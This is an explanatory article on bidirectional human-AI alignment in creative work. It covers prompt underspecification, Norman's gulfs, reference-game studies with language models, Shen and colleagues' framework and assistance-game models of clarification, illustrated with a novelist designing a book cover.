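# Bidirectional human-AI alignment in creative work: how users and AI tools adjust to each other's intent

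## The gap between what a user has in mind and what an AI tool makes

Bidirectional alignment is the process in which an AI tool adjusts to what its user wants while the user adjusts their requests and their expectations of the tool. Researchers in human-AI interaction use the term for much of what happens when someone makes an image, a text, a website or a piece of music with a generative tool. The user starts with an intent, an idea of the finished work that may be vague and may change along the way. The tool receives only a prompt, the text or other input that the user provides to describe what to make.

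Most of these tools use a large language model, a text-to-image model, or both. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, usually by turning random visual noise into a coherent image step by step. Developers refine many models by training on human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what ranked highly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that a model trained this way learns the preferences of the annotators who did the ranking. An individual user may want something else for a particular project.

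### Describing a result instead of making it

A user draws a line in a paint program by moving a pointer, but gets a picture from a generative tool by describing it and leaving the steps to the model. In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) base their account of human-AI interaction on this difference between invoking an operation and describing an outcome. They call agreement between the user and the AI on what the AI should make "specification alignment". They distinguish this from quality because a model can produce a photorealistic scene that omits details the user requested, or a poor picture that includes everything requested.

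A request is underspecified when it leaves open details the user cares about. For example, "Write a TODO app" does not specify the programming language, the platform or the features. Nearly all requests are underspecified to some degree, because speakers routinely omit what they expect a listener to fill in, and a full description of even a small app is tedious to write. In creative work, the user has often not decided on these details yet.

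People often leave out details of a request even when they have them at hand. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat window. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34 percent of the time.

Leaving one detail out of a request can make an AI tool's answer less useful. *How Specific Do I Need to Be* (2026) tested deep research agents, AI systems that search for sources and write up an answer, on queries from which the researchers had removed or blurred details. For a large share of the queries, the answers covered less of what the user needed when just one key detail was missing, and the loss was substantial when that detail was a limit on scope or a technical term. The precision of the citations did not change.

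How much this gap matters depends on who is prompting. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) argues that underspecification is a lesser problem for ordinary users than for developers, because developers' prompts have to work across many situations, while an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory response and can keep trying until they get it. That holds for someone who wants a single picture, but the number of tries still matters, and so does how they affect the user's idea of the picture.

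### Norman's gulfs and the gulf of envisioning

Interface researchers described this kind of problem long before generative AI. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a machine, which the field now usually credits to Donald Norman alone. The gulf of execution lies between the user's goal and the input the system requires. The gulf of evaluation lies between the system's output and the user's judgement of whether it meets the goal. The paper's example of the second is a person who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises but has only a gauge of its current level. The person has to watch the gauge for a while and calculate the rate. A dial showing the rate would narrow the gulf.

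Hutchins and colleagues argued that there are only two basic ways to narrow the gap: the designer can move the system toward the user, or the user can move toward the system. With generative tools, the first becomes AI-side adjustment, which is any change in the tool's behaviour that brings it closer to the user's intent, whether through training, questions, memory or feedback. The second is user-side adjustment, a change in the user's wording, expectations or goals that comes from experience with the tool. Hutchins and colleagues warned that a user who learns to think in the system's terms gains fluency, but that the change "may prevent some intentions from arising at all". Drift is user-side adjustment toward a model's habits that the user does not choose and may not notice.

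Both gulfs presuppose that the user knows what they want. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that this assumption fails with language models. In Norman's model of interaction, forming an intention is the second of seven stages, and interface research mostly took it for granted, since someone who clicks a "Bold" button presumably wants bold type. A prompt box has no such buttons, so the user has to form an intention without them. A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get a bland toast. A better prompt would mention that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and plays golf, and that the toast should be warm, a little funny and about five minutes long. To write that prompt, the user must already have done much of the planning for the toast.

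The distance between the first vague intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model will do with it is the gulf of envisioning. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps:

- The capability gap concerns what the model can do and how to frame the task for it. Cutting two pages to one involves many decisions about what to keep, and a user who hands the job over may not know which of them to spell out.
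- The instruction gap concerns wording. A listener tolerates many phrasings of the same wish, while small changes in a prompt can produce very different outputs.
- The intentionality gap concerns what output to expect. A user who has gone straight from a goal to a finished text has no plan of their own to compare it with, and cannot easily tell whether the model could do better.

The last of these differs from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which a clearer display can narrow. Here the output may already be perfectly clear, and what is missing is in the user's mind.

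Users can try again when an output isn't what they had in mind, but people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and refine it, so an early output can keep them from exploring alternatives. Subramonyam and colleagues also cite a study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who first handled and rearranged the objects made drawings that experts judged more original. A prompt box makes it easy to skip that stage. Their framework is theoretical, based on cognitive psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, and it doesn't measure how wide the gaps are or which of them causes users the most trouble.

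### How two people close the gap

People face a similar problem whenever they talk about something that has no agreed name. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied this problem in *Referring as a collaborative process* using tangrams, abstract figures made from seven simple shapes. Two students sat on opposite sides of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 figures. The director had the figures in a set order and described them one at a time so that the matcher could put her own set in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task six times with the same figures. Psychologists call this design a repeated reference game.

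One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". Across the eight pairs, the average number of words directors used per figure fell from 41 in the first round to 8 in the last, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs made errors on 2 percent of placements.

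Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the shorter descriptions by a process of presentation and acceptance. The director offers a description, and the matcher either accepts it, perhaps with just "okay", or signals that she needs more, in which case the two rework it until both believe she has understood. What they have accepted becomes part of their common ground, the things each assumes the other shares, and the next description can build on it. Matchers asked for more description on 36 percent of placements in the first round, 12 percent in the second and 3 percent in the last. Earlier work they cite found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

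In what has been called the literary model, a speaker composes one complete description, as if for a distant reader, and is solely responsible for it. Prompting an image tool that returns a picture without asking questions comes close to this.

### When one partner is a model

A model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed while someone uses it. The model can still pick up patterns from the conversation so far, which is input for each new reply. This is called in-context learning, and in principle it is enough for a model to start saying "the ice skater" once its partner has.

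In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had partners take turns describing ten tangrams over 50 rounds. The partners were people or copies of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. Human pairs shortened their messages from 20 words to 6 while their accuracy rose from 81 to 93 percent. Pairs of GPT-5 copies barely shortened theirs, from 58 words to 56, but reached 99 percent accuracy. Pairs of one person and one copy of GPT-5 started at 54 percent accuracy and reached only about 70 percent by the end. People mostly used analogies, while the model relied on geometry. When the model described figures to a human, it showed no reliable tendency to reuse wording that had just worked.

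The researchers then told the model to be brief and use analogies. Its messages became as short as people's and accuracy improved somewhat, but mixed pairs were still less accurate than human pairs, so wordiness alone cannot explain the failure. Jones and colleagues suspect that partners also need to see the figures in similar ways.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found a worse result with photographs of baskets and the later GPT-5.2. When the model described the baskets and a human matched them, accuracy began at 85 percent and fell by about 15 points a round, although the model had the full dialogue history. Some of the human matchers tried asking questions and gave up. Part of the decline occurred because the model sometimes described baskets in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues had also switched off the model's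 step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. In a few extra games between two copies of the model with reasoning on, accuracy stayed between 83 and 100 percent, so that setting may partly explain why accuracy fell so steeply.

Two models can use the same words without having learned them from each other. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) paired descriptions of the same tangram from GPT-5 agents that had never played together. Because of the agents' common training, their wording overlapped as much as that of real partners. When the researchers did the same with human descriptions, the overlap almost disappeared, because the human partners' agreement had come from their history together.

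A model with fixed weights can still shorten its messages as people do, if developers train it to do so beforehand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues had models play simulated games and trained the describing model to prefer the shortest description that the listener still understood. In later games with people, using photographs, its messages shrank by 41 percent and its success rose by about 15 percent, though its weights did not change during play. Training for success alone made messages longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports better performance in the same kind of game after training on data from natural human conversations. Ordinary training on human feedback tends to lengthen a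 model's responses, according to research that Vaduguru and colleagues cite.

A major way reference games simplify creative work is that the director knows exactly which figure is the target, and that figure doesn't change. A person making something new may have no fixed target.

### A book cover in four attempts

Suppose a novelist uses a chat-based image tool to make a cover for a crime novel set in a public swimming bath in Leeds in 1963.

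For her first attempt she types "cover for a crime novel set at a swimming pool". Before generating anything, the tool asks whether she wants a photograph or an illustration. This is a clarifying question, asked before or during generation to narrow down the user's intent. She had not thought about that choice. She picks illustration and gets a sunlit hotel pool with palm trees and a body in the water.

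On the second attempt she adds the details she had left out: indoors, white tiles, northern England, winter, 1963. She knew them from the start, but after two years with the book they seemed too obvious to mention. The building is now right, but the picture looks glossy, like a video game.

She wants the picture to resemble the old paperbacks on her shelf but does not know what to call that look, so she uploads a photograph of one and asks the tool to describe it. The tool returns "screen print", "flat colour" and "limited palette". She adds those words to the prompt, and the third picture has the right style. She has learned the tool's vocabulary. The image generator Midjourney has a similar command, "describe", which returns four possible prompts for an uploaded picture. Terry and colleagues count it as a case of bidirectional alignment because users learn from it how to word their prompts.

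In the third picture, the body happens to lie so near the edge that the pool looks empty. She finds the empty pool more frightening than the body, so she changes her mind and asks for a fourth picture with no body.

The tool adjusted only by asking the clarifying question; she made the other three changes. If she starts a new conversation for the sequel, she will still remember "screen print," but the tool will have it only if the product stores such details and gives them to the model.

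In a log of her prompts, the second and fourth attempts would look similar, each with a few words changed, even though in one she was adjusting the prompt to fit the same intent and in the other her intent had changed. A researcher with only the log would have to guess which attempt involved a change of intent. Even the novelist might struggle to say whether the empty pool was a discovery or she had fixated on a picture that happened to come up.

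## Proposals to define alignment as a two-way process

Researchers in AI safety usually define alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Under this definition, only the AI has to adjust. In 2024 Hua Shen, then at the University of Michigan, and a team from human-computer interaction, language processing and machine learning reviewed more than 400 papers and proposed a broader definition, bidirectional human-AI alignment. In *Position*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) later turned the review into an argument to the whole field at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

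The definition has two parts. To "align AI to humans" is to use what people specify to train, steer or customise an AI system. To "align humans to AI" is to help people understand, criticise and work with AI systems, and adapt to them as they advance. Researchers had long studied both, but the team proposed treating them as two directions of one process and giving them equal emphasis, because using AI changes how people think and act, which in turn changes what they need from it. One study in the review found that an AI assistant changed how people wrote and how they saw their own writing, which created new requirements for the next assistant.

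### A framework drawn from 411 papers

The team began with 34,213 papers from January 2019 to January 2024, mostly from the main conferences in its three fields. A search for words such as "human", "alignment" and "value" in titles and abstracts cut these to 2,136. Team members then kept the 411 papers that could help answer at least one of six questions, such as how developers had quantified human values or which interfaces help people work with AI. Once the framework was final, two authors independently coded each paper against it and agreed 78 percent of the time, a raw figure that includes matches expected by chance.

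The team concentrated on language models and left out papers on art and design tasks, audio, video and pure computer vision. It argues that the results carry over to other kinds of model, and the framework does include AI's effects on human creativity. But these exclusions removed most research on making pictures or music, so applying the framework there is an extrapolation.

Each half of the definition has two research questions. For aligning AI to humans, the team asked first which human values researchers study and how people convey them to an AI system, and second how developers build those values in. For aligning humans to AI, it asked first how people learn to perceive, explain and critique AI, and second how people and societies change their behaviour in response to it. *Human-AI Alignment*, a conference tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), divides the four questions into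 11 narrower ones and 27 dimensions.

Some of these dimensions suit creative work well. The team separates explicit feedback, such as a rating, a written request or a sketch, from implicit feedback, such as the options a person discards. The novelist with the swimming-bath cover gave explicit feedback when she asked for white tiles, and implicit feedback when she abandoned the sunlit hotel pool. Other dimensions are only distantly related to how one person uses one tool. For example, aligning humans to AI includes government regulation, misinformation and job displacement.

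### What an AI system might align with

Neither direction of alignment is well defined until someone specifies what the AI system should align with. Terry and colleagues quote six candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. The novelist's cover shows how these can differ. The hotel pool matched her instructions, since she had typed only "swimming pool", but she intended a tiled bath in Leeds. Her choices, such as which pictures she keeps working on, show her revealed preferences. Her ideal preferences are what she would choose if she had seen every possible cover and thought it over. A cover that sold more copies might serve her interests even if she disliked it. Values concern right and wrong, including how other people are treated, such as the illustrator whose old paperback she uploaded.

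The 2024 review counts work toward any of the six as alignment research but concentrates on values, and recommends that AI systems align with the varied values of the people they affect. It sorts these values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, whose categories include security, achievement and benevolence, and adds a group for what people want from AI tools, such as usability. Schwartz defines a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations. The novelist's wish for flat colour on one book cover doesn't fit that definition because it is part of her intent for a single picture. A tool could therefore align with all her values and still draw the pool in a way she didn't intend.

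### The gaps, and the changes in 2025

The team also counted how many papers addressed each dimension. On the AI side, most relied on explicit feedback. Few inferred what people wanted from their behaviour, and few adjusted a model while someone was using it rather than during training. Researchers used automatic tests much more often than tests with people. Machine-learning papers mostly collected ratings and rankings, while papers in human-computer interaction drew on a wider range of input, including sketches, which may be the easiest way for an illustrator to show what she wants. Developers seldom used these other kinds of input to train models.

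On the human side, many papers explained an AI system's decisions so that people could judge whether to rely on it. Few taught the general skills people need to use AI well, and most studies of collaboration assumed an assistant less capable than its user. There was also little work on auditing AI systems for a range of ethical values, or on AI's effects on society. These counts stop in January 2024, 14 months after the release of ChatGPT, so they exclude later work that may have filled some of the gaps.

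The 2025 version keeps the two halves and four questions of the 2024 review, whose purpose was to clarify terms and sort the literature. Shen and colleagues now aim to persuade the research community to define "alignment" explicitly, in a way that allows both people and AI to change. They name the main gaps as long-term interaction design, the modelling of human values, and mutual understanding. Their summary of the human half lists societal adaptation alongside cognitive and behavioural adaptation, though the 2024 review's fourth question already covered society.

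The wording also changed from "align humans to AI" to "align humans with AI". The 2024 review mostly describes this half of alignment as research into how people adapt, and gives support for people as the reason to do that research. In the tutorial, Shen and colleagues instead defined this half by the support itself, as alignment that "supports humans" in understanding, critiquing, working with and adapting to AI.

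Workshop descriptions of the concept set a stronger condition than the framework does. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe an ongoing, reciprocal process in which humans and AI systems both adapt. In a later proposal, *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) write that the two "co-adapt". A study of how people interpret an AI system's explanations fits the human half of the framework even if the system never changes, but a process is reciprocal only if each side's adjustment affects the other's.

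### Three kinds of alignment in a single request

Terry and colleagues borrow the word "bidirectional" from the Shen framework, to which two of them, Michael Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris, also contributed. They consider a much smaller setting, in which one person makes one request. They divide this interaction into three steps (the user gives input, the AI acts on it, and the user assesses the output) and define a kind of alignment for each.

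Specification alignment concerns the input. For example, a user types "Write a TODO app", and the coding assistant replies with its interpretation, an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. The user can correct this before the assistant writes any code. The assistant could also write the code first and then describe it, which saves time if the guess was good or the result is easy to edit. Terry and colleagues advise against acting first when the action is costly, unsafe or impossible to undo.

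Process alignment concerns how the AI does the work. For example, an assistant building an app names the libraries and coding style it will use, and the user can object or decide to write part of the app in order to learn. Process alignment is harder with image generators, because a model that starts from random noise works nothing like a person drawing, and the user has few natural places to step in. A research system called PromptPaint lets the user step in by swapping one prompt for another partway through generation.

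When direct control is impractical, a tool can work backwards from its result to a simpler, editable version of the process, which Terry and colleagues call a surrogate process. In one spreadsheet system, the AI writes code and the system translates it into plain-language steps that the user can edit. The AI then writes new code from the edited steps.

Evaluation alignment concerns the output. A user who requests a TODO app has to find out whether it works, so the assistant might run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which faulty code does no damage, and add comments to the code. Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that an output meets the user's goal from understanding the output, which takes more work from both the user and the tool. People can usually check a picture at a glance, but the paper suggests that even then a tool could link the words of a prompt to the regions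 of the picture that show them.

Each kind of alignment has a matching gulf, modelled on Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation. The specification gulf corresponds to execution and the validation gulf to evaluation. The process gulf spans both, since a user may want to control the process beforehand or inspect it afterwards.

In this scheme, alignment is bidirectional when the AI also informs the user about itself. Terry and colleagues give the example of a user who requests code in a new programming language absent from the model's training data. The assistant replies that it can't write the code, which gives the user a more accurate idea of the tool. Here, as with Midjourney's "describe" command, the user learns what the tool can do or how to ask for it, but the user's goal stays the same. Terry and colleagues' sense of "bidirectional" does not cover the novelist's change of goal when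 she removed the body from her cover because the empty pool frightened her more.

### How often both sides adapt

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapts in each. They began with 124 candidates, kept 44 after reading them in full, and added six by following citations. The works cover clinical decisions, robots and group discussions as well as language models, so the counts are not specific to creative tools.

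Neither the human nor the AI adapts in 23 of the 50 works, because each is designed around a single encounter. Only the AI adapts in 8, for instance by learning a user's preferences from their edits, and only the human adapts in 12. Both adapt in just 7. In one of these, an AI mediator drafts statements meant to express a group's common ground, and both the statements and the members' positions change over several rounds.

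Only 11 of the works observe people beyond a single episode. Mutual adaptation and the loss of skills develop over time, which limits what the other works could have found. Moghaddam and Alipour aimed to cover the range of mechanisms, not the whole literature, so seven in 50 is not an estimate of how common mutual adaptation is. It does suggest that there is little direct evidence so far for the reciprocal process in the workshop descriptions.

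The 12 works in which the human adapts describe both good and bad outcomes. Some people form a more accurate idea of what the AI does well and rely on it more selectively. But repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinct knowledge that made a person useful alongside the AI. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that human adaptation "is not automatically benign". The corresponding worry in creative work is drift.

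### Matching the labels

Moghaddam and Alipour put the side that changes first, so "AI→human" means that the AI adapts to the human. A reader could easily take the arrow the other way, to mean that the AI influences the human. For example, if a writing assistant makes its users' prose more alike, a reader might label this "AI→human", but it is "human→AI" in Moghaddam and Alipour's scheme because the users change.

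| Source | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Align AI to (later "with") humans | AI-side adjustment, including general training before anyone uses the tool |
| Shen and colleagues | Align humans to (later "with") AI | User-side adjustment, plus changes in society at large |
| Terry and colleagues | Bidirectional alignment | AI-side adjustment, plus user-side adjustment when the tool explains its abilities |
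| Moghaddam and Alipour | AI→human | AI-side adjustment |
| Moghaddam and Alipour | Human→AI | User-side adjustment, including harmful kinds |
| Moghaddam and Alipour | Mutual co-adaptation | Both |

The match is imperfect. Terry and colleagues treat dialogue that helps users clarify their intent as a way of aligning the AI to the user, while the 2024 review lists conversational interfaces that draw out people's values under aligning humans to AI, even though Michael Terry co-wrote both papers. When an image tool asks "photograph or illustration?", the tool is adjusting to the user, but if the question also makes the user reconsider the picture, the user is adjusting too.

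### Whether learning a tool is alignment

People also learn to use lathes, cameras and spreadsheets, and they don't usually call that alignment. A critic could say that the novelist who picked up the term "screen print" was simply learning, and that interface researchers already had words for this, such as "mental model", a person's idea of how a system works. Calling it alignment might also do harm. If alignment is a property that an AI system has or lacks, a poor tool should not count as better aligned because a skilled user gets good results from it.

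Proponents reply that AI affects what people want as well as how they ask for it. The 2024 review quotes earlier research on how AI agents influence people's underlying intentions and strategies. In their tutorial, Shen and colleagues take up a question from the AI researcher Micah Carroll and his co-authors about which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change over time, possibly because of the AI. If a developer checks an image tool only against what its users want at the end of a session, the tool could score well because it made the right pictures or because it led its users to want the pictures it makes. Someone would have to study the users to find out which had happened.

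Some of what the bidirectional alignment framework calls aligning humans to AI is ordinary learning to use a tool. A user who learns that a generator responds to "flat colour" still has the same goal, much like a photographer who learns which camera setting blurs the background. There is good reason to study changes in people's goals as alignment, because the tool is then changing the intent by which people would judge it. This influence is not unique to AI, however, and Hutchins and colleagues warned of it in ordinary interfaces in 1985.

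### Who has to adjust

"Align humans to AI" can also sound as if the wrong people are being told to change. If a tool returns a poor picture, its developer could blame the user's prompt and offer a course in prompting, even though the developer, not the user, chose the training data, interface and default style. Talk of adapting to AI's advances adds to the impression that the technology's course is fixed and people must keep up.

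The framework's human half goes beyond compliance, however, and includes auditing AI systems, deciding when not to use them, regulating them and intervening when they go wrong. Shen and colleagues describe people as designers and overseers of AI, and also as subjects vulnerable to persuasion and manipulation, which does not suggest that users should simply conform. They present the human half as an addition to developers' work on the AI, not a replacement for it. The change from "to" to "with" also softens the phrase, whether or not the team meant it to address this worry.

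This reply answers the charge that the proponents want obedient users, but it doesn't settle who should have adjusted in a particular case. Users can adapt to a fault in a tool by working around it, or by learning to spot it and reject the result, but the next user will meet the same fault unless the developer repairs it. With the swimming-bath cover, the tool asked one question and the novelist made three changes. The framework can describe that division of labour but gives no rule for deciding whether it was fair. Deciding that would require weighing her extra attempts, and any ideas she gave up, against the cost of building a tool that asks better questions and the annoyance of answering them.

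### Whether anyone can test it

Two-way alignment covers prompt wording, trust, regulation and job losses, so the concept may be too broad for any finding to count against it. Under the framework, people who improve their prompts are aligning to AI, but giving up on the tool also fits, because there is a category for selective adoption.

The proponents' best answer is that the 2024 review offers the framework as a reference for later research, not as a hypothesis. Such a reference is useful if it shows where studies are missing, as the counts of papers did. Others can then test its parts. According to Moghaddam and Alipour, a test of adaptation over time would need the same partners to work together repeatedly. Researchers would compare each result with what the better of the two could have done alone, and would track how people's reliance on the AI changes instead of measuring it once at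 the end.

The answer works for the map, but proponents who call the process reciprocal also claim that each side's adjustment affects the other's, which could be false. Suppose 100 illustrators use an image tool for three months. For half of them, the tool learns from the pictures they keep and discard, and for the other half it doesn't change. If adaptation is reciprocal, the two groups should come to write their prompts differently, because only one group is using a tool that adapts to them. If their prompts develop in the same way, the tool's learning hasn't affected the users' learning, and "bidirectional" only describes two adjustments that happen side by side.

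Moghaddam and Alipour's comparison of a human-AI team with the better partner working alone would be harder to make for the illustrator than for a doctor, whose diagnosis can be right or wrong regardless of who makes it. The illustrator usually judges her own picture, and her standards may also have changed after three months with the tool.

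## A formal model in which the person teaches and the machine infers

Game theory offers a precise model of two-way alignment, in which each side's best behaviour depends on what the other does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, also called an assistance game, between a person who knows the goal and a robot that has to infer it. The robot can be any AI tool.

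The game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. These methods usually assume that people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare coffee is or explain what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

### The elements of the game

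The game has seven elements:

- The states are the situations that can arise, such as the pictures and messages so far.
- Each player has a set of actions.
- A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- The goal, written θ, is one of a set of possible goals. Only the person sees it, and it stays the same throughout.
- The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) scores each step, given the state s, the person's action aᴴ and the robot's action aᴿ. Both players receive the same score.
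- Both players know how likely each goal and starting state is before play begins.
- A discount factor between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less.

For the novelist with the swimming-bath cover, θ would be her intent. Her actions would be prompts, the tool's actions would be pictures and questions, and the reward would measure how well the cover matched her intent.

Each player follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The best pair of policies earns the highest expected total reward. The game does not directly reward teaching or learning, but both help because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible goal.

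### Why acting as if alone teaches less

In one example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes a large batch by itself. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she acted as if alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, so she would have lost 0.02 on her own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's.

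In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If she acted as if she were alone, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot across a grid whose squares had different values. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator also visited other valuable areas. Across 500 random goals, robots taught this way came closer to the reward they could have earned if they had known the goal.

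The best pair of policies requires the players to agree on their strategies before the person learns the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic.

### Informative actions and pragmatic readings

Without such an agreement, the players' reasoning about each other has no obvious end. The robot estimates the person's goal, the person estimates the robot's estimate, and so on. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) resolve this with a model from research on human teaching. The person is pedagogic, meaning she considers what the robot will learn from her actions when she chooses them. The robot is pragmatic, meaning it interprets her actions as chosen in this way. In a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, her way of choosing and the robot's way of interpreting are consistent with each other.

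In the model, the probability that she chooses an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, given her goal and the robot's current belief. β measures how reliably she picks the best action. Near zero she chooses at random, and at very high values she almost never errs. The robot then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted as she did. Q depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on Q, so Fisac and colleagues solve for both together, working backwards from the end of the task.

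In a test in a simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the person waits. A robot that reads her actions literally doesn't work out that she wants soup, but a pragmatic robot does, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

With four recipes and the person's reliability (β) set to 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a literal robot paired with a person who ignored what it would infer. When the person was much less reliable (β = 1), the rates fell to 29 and 24 percent. The people were simulated, and the game did not let them name the meal they wanted.

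A game can also have more than one equilibrium. If a person has a red button and a blue button for requesting red and blue objects, pressing the red button to request a blue object works as long as the robot interprets it that way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students settled on names like "the ice skater" by talking, but these equations don't determine which convention two partners will reach.

### What "moody" tells an image tool

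Suppose the user of an image tool wants a moody picture of either an empty room (intent A) or a room with someone in it (intent B), and the two intents are equally likely. The prompt "moody" fits both, while "moody, empty room" fits only A. A literal reader only rules out intents that don't fit the prompt, so after "moody" the probability of A stays at 1/2.

A pragmatic reader also considers what she could have typed instead. Suppose users who want A add "empty room" 80 percent of the time, and users who want B always type just "moody". Then:

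P(A given "moody") = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

The missing words count as evidence, like the missing spinach.

Now suppose she types "moody" whichever room she wants, perhaps because the emptiness seems too obvious to mention, as the white tiles did to the novelist. The correct probability of A is then 1/2, but the pragmatic tool still assigns it 1/6, so it gives her a room with a person in it even when she wants an empty one.

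This error is especially costly if it stops the tool from asking. Suppose the right picture is worth 1 point and the wrong one nothing, and a clarifying question always reveals the intent but costs the user 0.2 points in time and annoyance. After "moody", the literal tool expects 0.5 points from guessing and 0.8 from asking, so it asks. The pragmatic tool expects 0.83 from drawing B immediately, so it doesn't. The average scores are:

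| User | Literal tool | Pragmatic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adds "empty room" 80 percent of the time when she wants it | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Always types just "moody" | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The pragmatic tool gains 0.02 when its assumption about the user is right and loses 0.30 when it is wrong. These amounts depend on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty were less than 1/6 of a point, both tools would ask and their scores would be equal.

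In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ranked four pairings of robot and person in games with a shared payoff. A pragmatic robot with a pedagogic person does best, followed by a literal robot with a pedagogic person, then a literal robot with a literal person. A pragmatic robot with a literal person does worst. They proved that this order holds in any such game, apart from possible ties, if each robot responds optimally to the kind of person it expects and teaching a literal robot doesn't lower the score.

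Milli and Dragan then ran a literal and a pragmatic inference program on the recorded routes of 60 people moving across a grid of coloured tiles, to see which program could better identify the colours that lost people points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic program did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal one did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic program did no better than the literal one.

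One reason is that people varied. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people in the teaching group. But in simulations, this mix lowered the pragmatic program's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. For an image tool with many kinds of users, these results favour reading prompts literally and asking when the intent is unclear.

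### Larger games and real people

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation exponentially and found that teaching also emerged in larger games. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), however, this kind of planning is still too slow to run while someone is using the robot. That paper's faster method is exact only for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

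*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used approximations to train an assistant that helps a person build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicts the person's goal and next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose how to help. The assistant trained with a simulated builder based partly on recordings of five people.

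Human participants then rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how the assistant learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it would remove others. The AI's adjustment helped people, but each participant built the same given house five times, so nobody had to decide what to build.

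*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to conversations with language models. Its assistant lists possible intents, simulates the user's answers to a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, much like the tools in the "moody" example. On household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant, it often acted first instead of asking. The users were language models, and the researchers had given each one its intent in advance.

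### A goal the person already knows

The game assumes that both players share one reward. A commercial tool might not meet this assumption if its developer also trained it to save computing time or keep people subscribed, but this could happen as easily with a tax assistant as with an image tool.

In creative work, it is less safe to assume that the person has a fixed goal and knows it. The novelist changed her mind about the body partway through, so she had no single θ to teach from the start.

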